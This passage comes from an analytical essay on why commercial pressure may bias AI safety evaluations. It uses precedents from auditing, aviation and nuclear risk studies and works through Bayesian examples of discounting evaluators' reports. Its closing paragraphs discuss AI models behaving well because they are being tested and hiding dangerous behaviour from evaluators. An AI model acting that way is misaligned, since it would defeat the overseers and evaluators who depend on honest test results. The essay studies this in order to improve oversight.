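But the people who spoke up usually suffered for it. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client, and there was no significant evidence that they gained new ones. Among employees who gave their names, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards made employees more likely to speak up. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed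 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect. If AI companies are similar, rewards may lead more employees to speak up than the protections in California's SB 53 will.

AI companies have a reason to find fault with their rivals' systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's. But a company may be lenient if it expects the rival to treat it the same way, and it can't test a rival's unreleased model without permission.

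Concern for their reputation has sometimes led companies to support safety. In the 1920s, leaders of the American aviation industry backed federal safety rules because they thought frightened passengers would hold the business back. Airlines can't hide crashes from the public. But a bad reputation spreads to companies that have done nothing wrong. In 2008 a Chinese producer's contaminated baby formula put thousands of babies in hospital, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, consumers distrusted Chinese milk in general for at least a decade. A company that suffers only part of the damage from a scandal has too little reason to prevent one.

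*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) argues that mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting stabilise information about medicines and aircraft in a way that private incentives do not. Those industries are less strict than writers on AI sometimes suggest. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) says that aviation does not accept manufacturers' own word that their aircraft are safe, but Boeing itself certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

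### Dangers that no outcome will confirm

Inflation figures and bond ratings could eventually be checked against what happened, but nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out whether reports on AI were too mild. This makes distortion harder to punish, but it can still be measured. The engineers in Gujarat exposed false readings without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the risk of disasters too rare to count. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures and combined their probabilities. If a pump fails once in every 100 uses and its backup independently fails at the same rate, both will fail together once in 10,000 uses. The method works only if engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues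 think this makes it a poor fit for AI systems, which people use for almost anything. An evaluator can still measure parts of the problem, such as how often a monitor catches a staged attack, but multiplying those measurements together won't give a trustworthy probability of catastrophe.

Forensic science offers a way to check the evaluators instead. Forensic laboratories test their examiners on samples whose answers the organisers already know. Kalkar and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI evaluators and, where feasible, hiding the test cases among their routine work. For instance, a company could send evaluators a model that it had deliberately trained to have a dangerous habit. The results would show how often evaluators miss real dangers and raise false alarms. If the evaluators thought they were doing ordinary work for a client they wanted to keep, the results would also reflect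 the effect of pressure.

### How much to discount a report

Until somebody collects such figures, readers have to guess, but they can at least work out what their guesses imply. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. An honest evaluator raises an alarm about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If she reports no alarm, the chance of danger falls to

0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%.

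Now suppose that pressure suppresses half of all alarms. She raises one about only 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, so her reassurance lowers the chance of danger only to

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14%.

This would reverse the decision of a regulator who blocks any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. After an alarm, however, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 67% in both cases, because the pressure removes true and false alarms in the same proportion. An alarm may even be stronger evidence under pressure, since false alarms usually rest on weaker evidence and are easier to suppress. If pressure removed half of the true alarms and four-fifths of the false ones, the chance of danger after an alarm would be 83%.

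An incentive to sound alarmed has the opposite effect. Suppose the evaluator's donors reward frightening results, and she turns half of her reassuring reports into alarms. She now raises an alarm about 90% of dangerous models and 55% of safe ones. Her alarms lose most of their value as evidence of danger, but her remaining reassuring reports are as informative as an honest evaluator's.

| Pressure on the evaluator | Chance of danger after reassurance | Chance of danger after an alarm |
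|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 67% |
| Suppresses half of all alarms | 14% | 67% |
| Turns half of all reassurances into alarms | 5% | 29% |
| One or the other, equally likely | 11% | 35% |

The bottom row is for a reader who knows the evaluator is under pressure but not in which direction. Both kinds of report are then weaker evidence than an honest evaluator's, so not knowing the direction is no reason to take either at face value.

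How much to discount a reassuring report depends heavily on how many alarms pressure suppresses. When plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors, the auditors seem to have hidden almost nine in ten of the chimney readings that were over the limit. If AI evaluators hid alarms at that rate, a reassuring report would lower the 20% only to about 19%. Nobody has shown that they hide anywhere near that many, and METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic suggests that they don't.

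These figures also apply to a reader who sees only the verdict. A report that sets out its evidence needs a smaller discount, because other people can check whether the evidence supports the verdict. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic needs a larger discount, whether its findings are reassuring or alarming, because most of the best evidence is missing.

### What has no close precedent

The third premise would fail if something specific to AI cancelled the effect of pressure, but AI's most unusual features mostly seem to make that effect worse.

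One difference is how quickly companies change their models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, changes to an AI system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, and companies sometimes update a model while evaluators are still testing it. A company can therefore dismiss an unwelcome result as out of date, and will often be right. But fast turnover also helps evaluators build up a track record sooner, since it may take only a few months to find out whether a prediction about the next model was correct.

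A few companies also hold most of the evidence. Asbestos and oil companies hid what they knew for decades, but outside scientists could eventually examine sick workers or measure the atmosphere. Outside scientists have no comparable way to study an AI model that only a company's staff use. A company can also avoid learning things it would have to disclose by not collecting the data, which leaves no draft to leak and no result for outsiders to repeat. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claims that the company had deleted evidence of harm to children, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some sensitive data about children using its virtual-reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

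One difference from past cases is that an AI model may behave well because it is being tested. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, and investigators could question them about it. A model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone at the AI company intending it or knowing about it.

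Models that hide dangerous behaviour during tests weaken even an honest evaluator's report. Suppose dangerous models do this in half of the tests that would have exposed them. The evaluator then raises an alarm about 40% of dangerous models and still 10% of safe ones. Her reassurance lowers the chance of danger from 20% to only 14%, about the same as if the models hid nothing but pressure suppressed half of her alarms. Her alarms raise the chance only to 50%. If models hide their behaviour and pressure also suppresses half of her alarms, her reassurance lowers the chance only to 17%. Making her fully independent would bring that figure back down to 14%, but getting it to 5% would also take tests that the models can't recognise.
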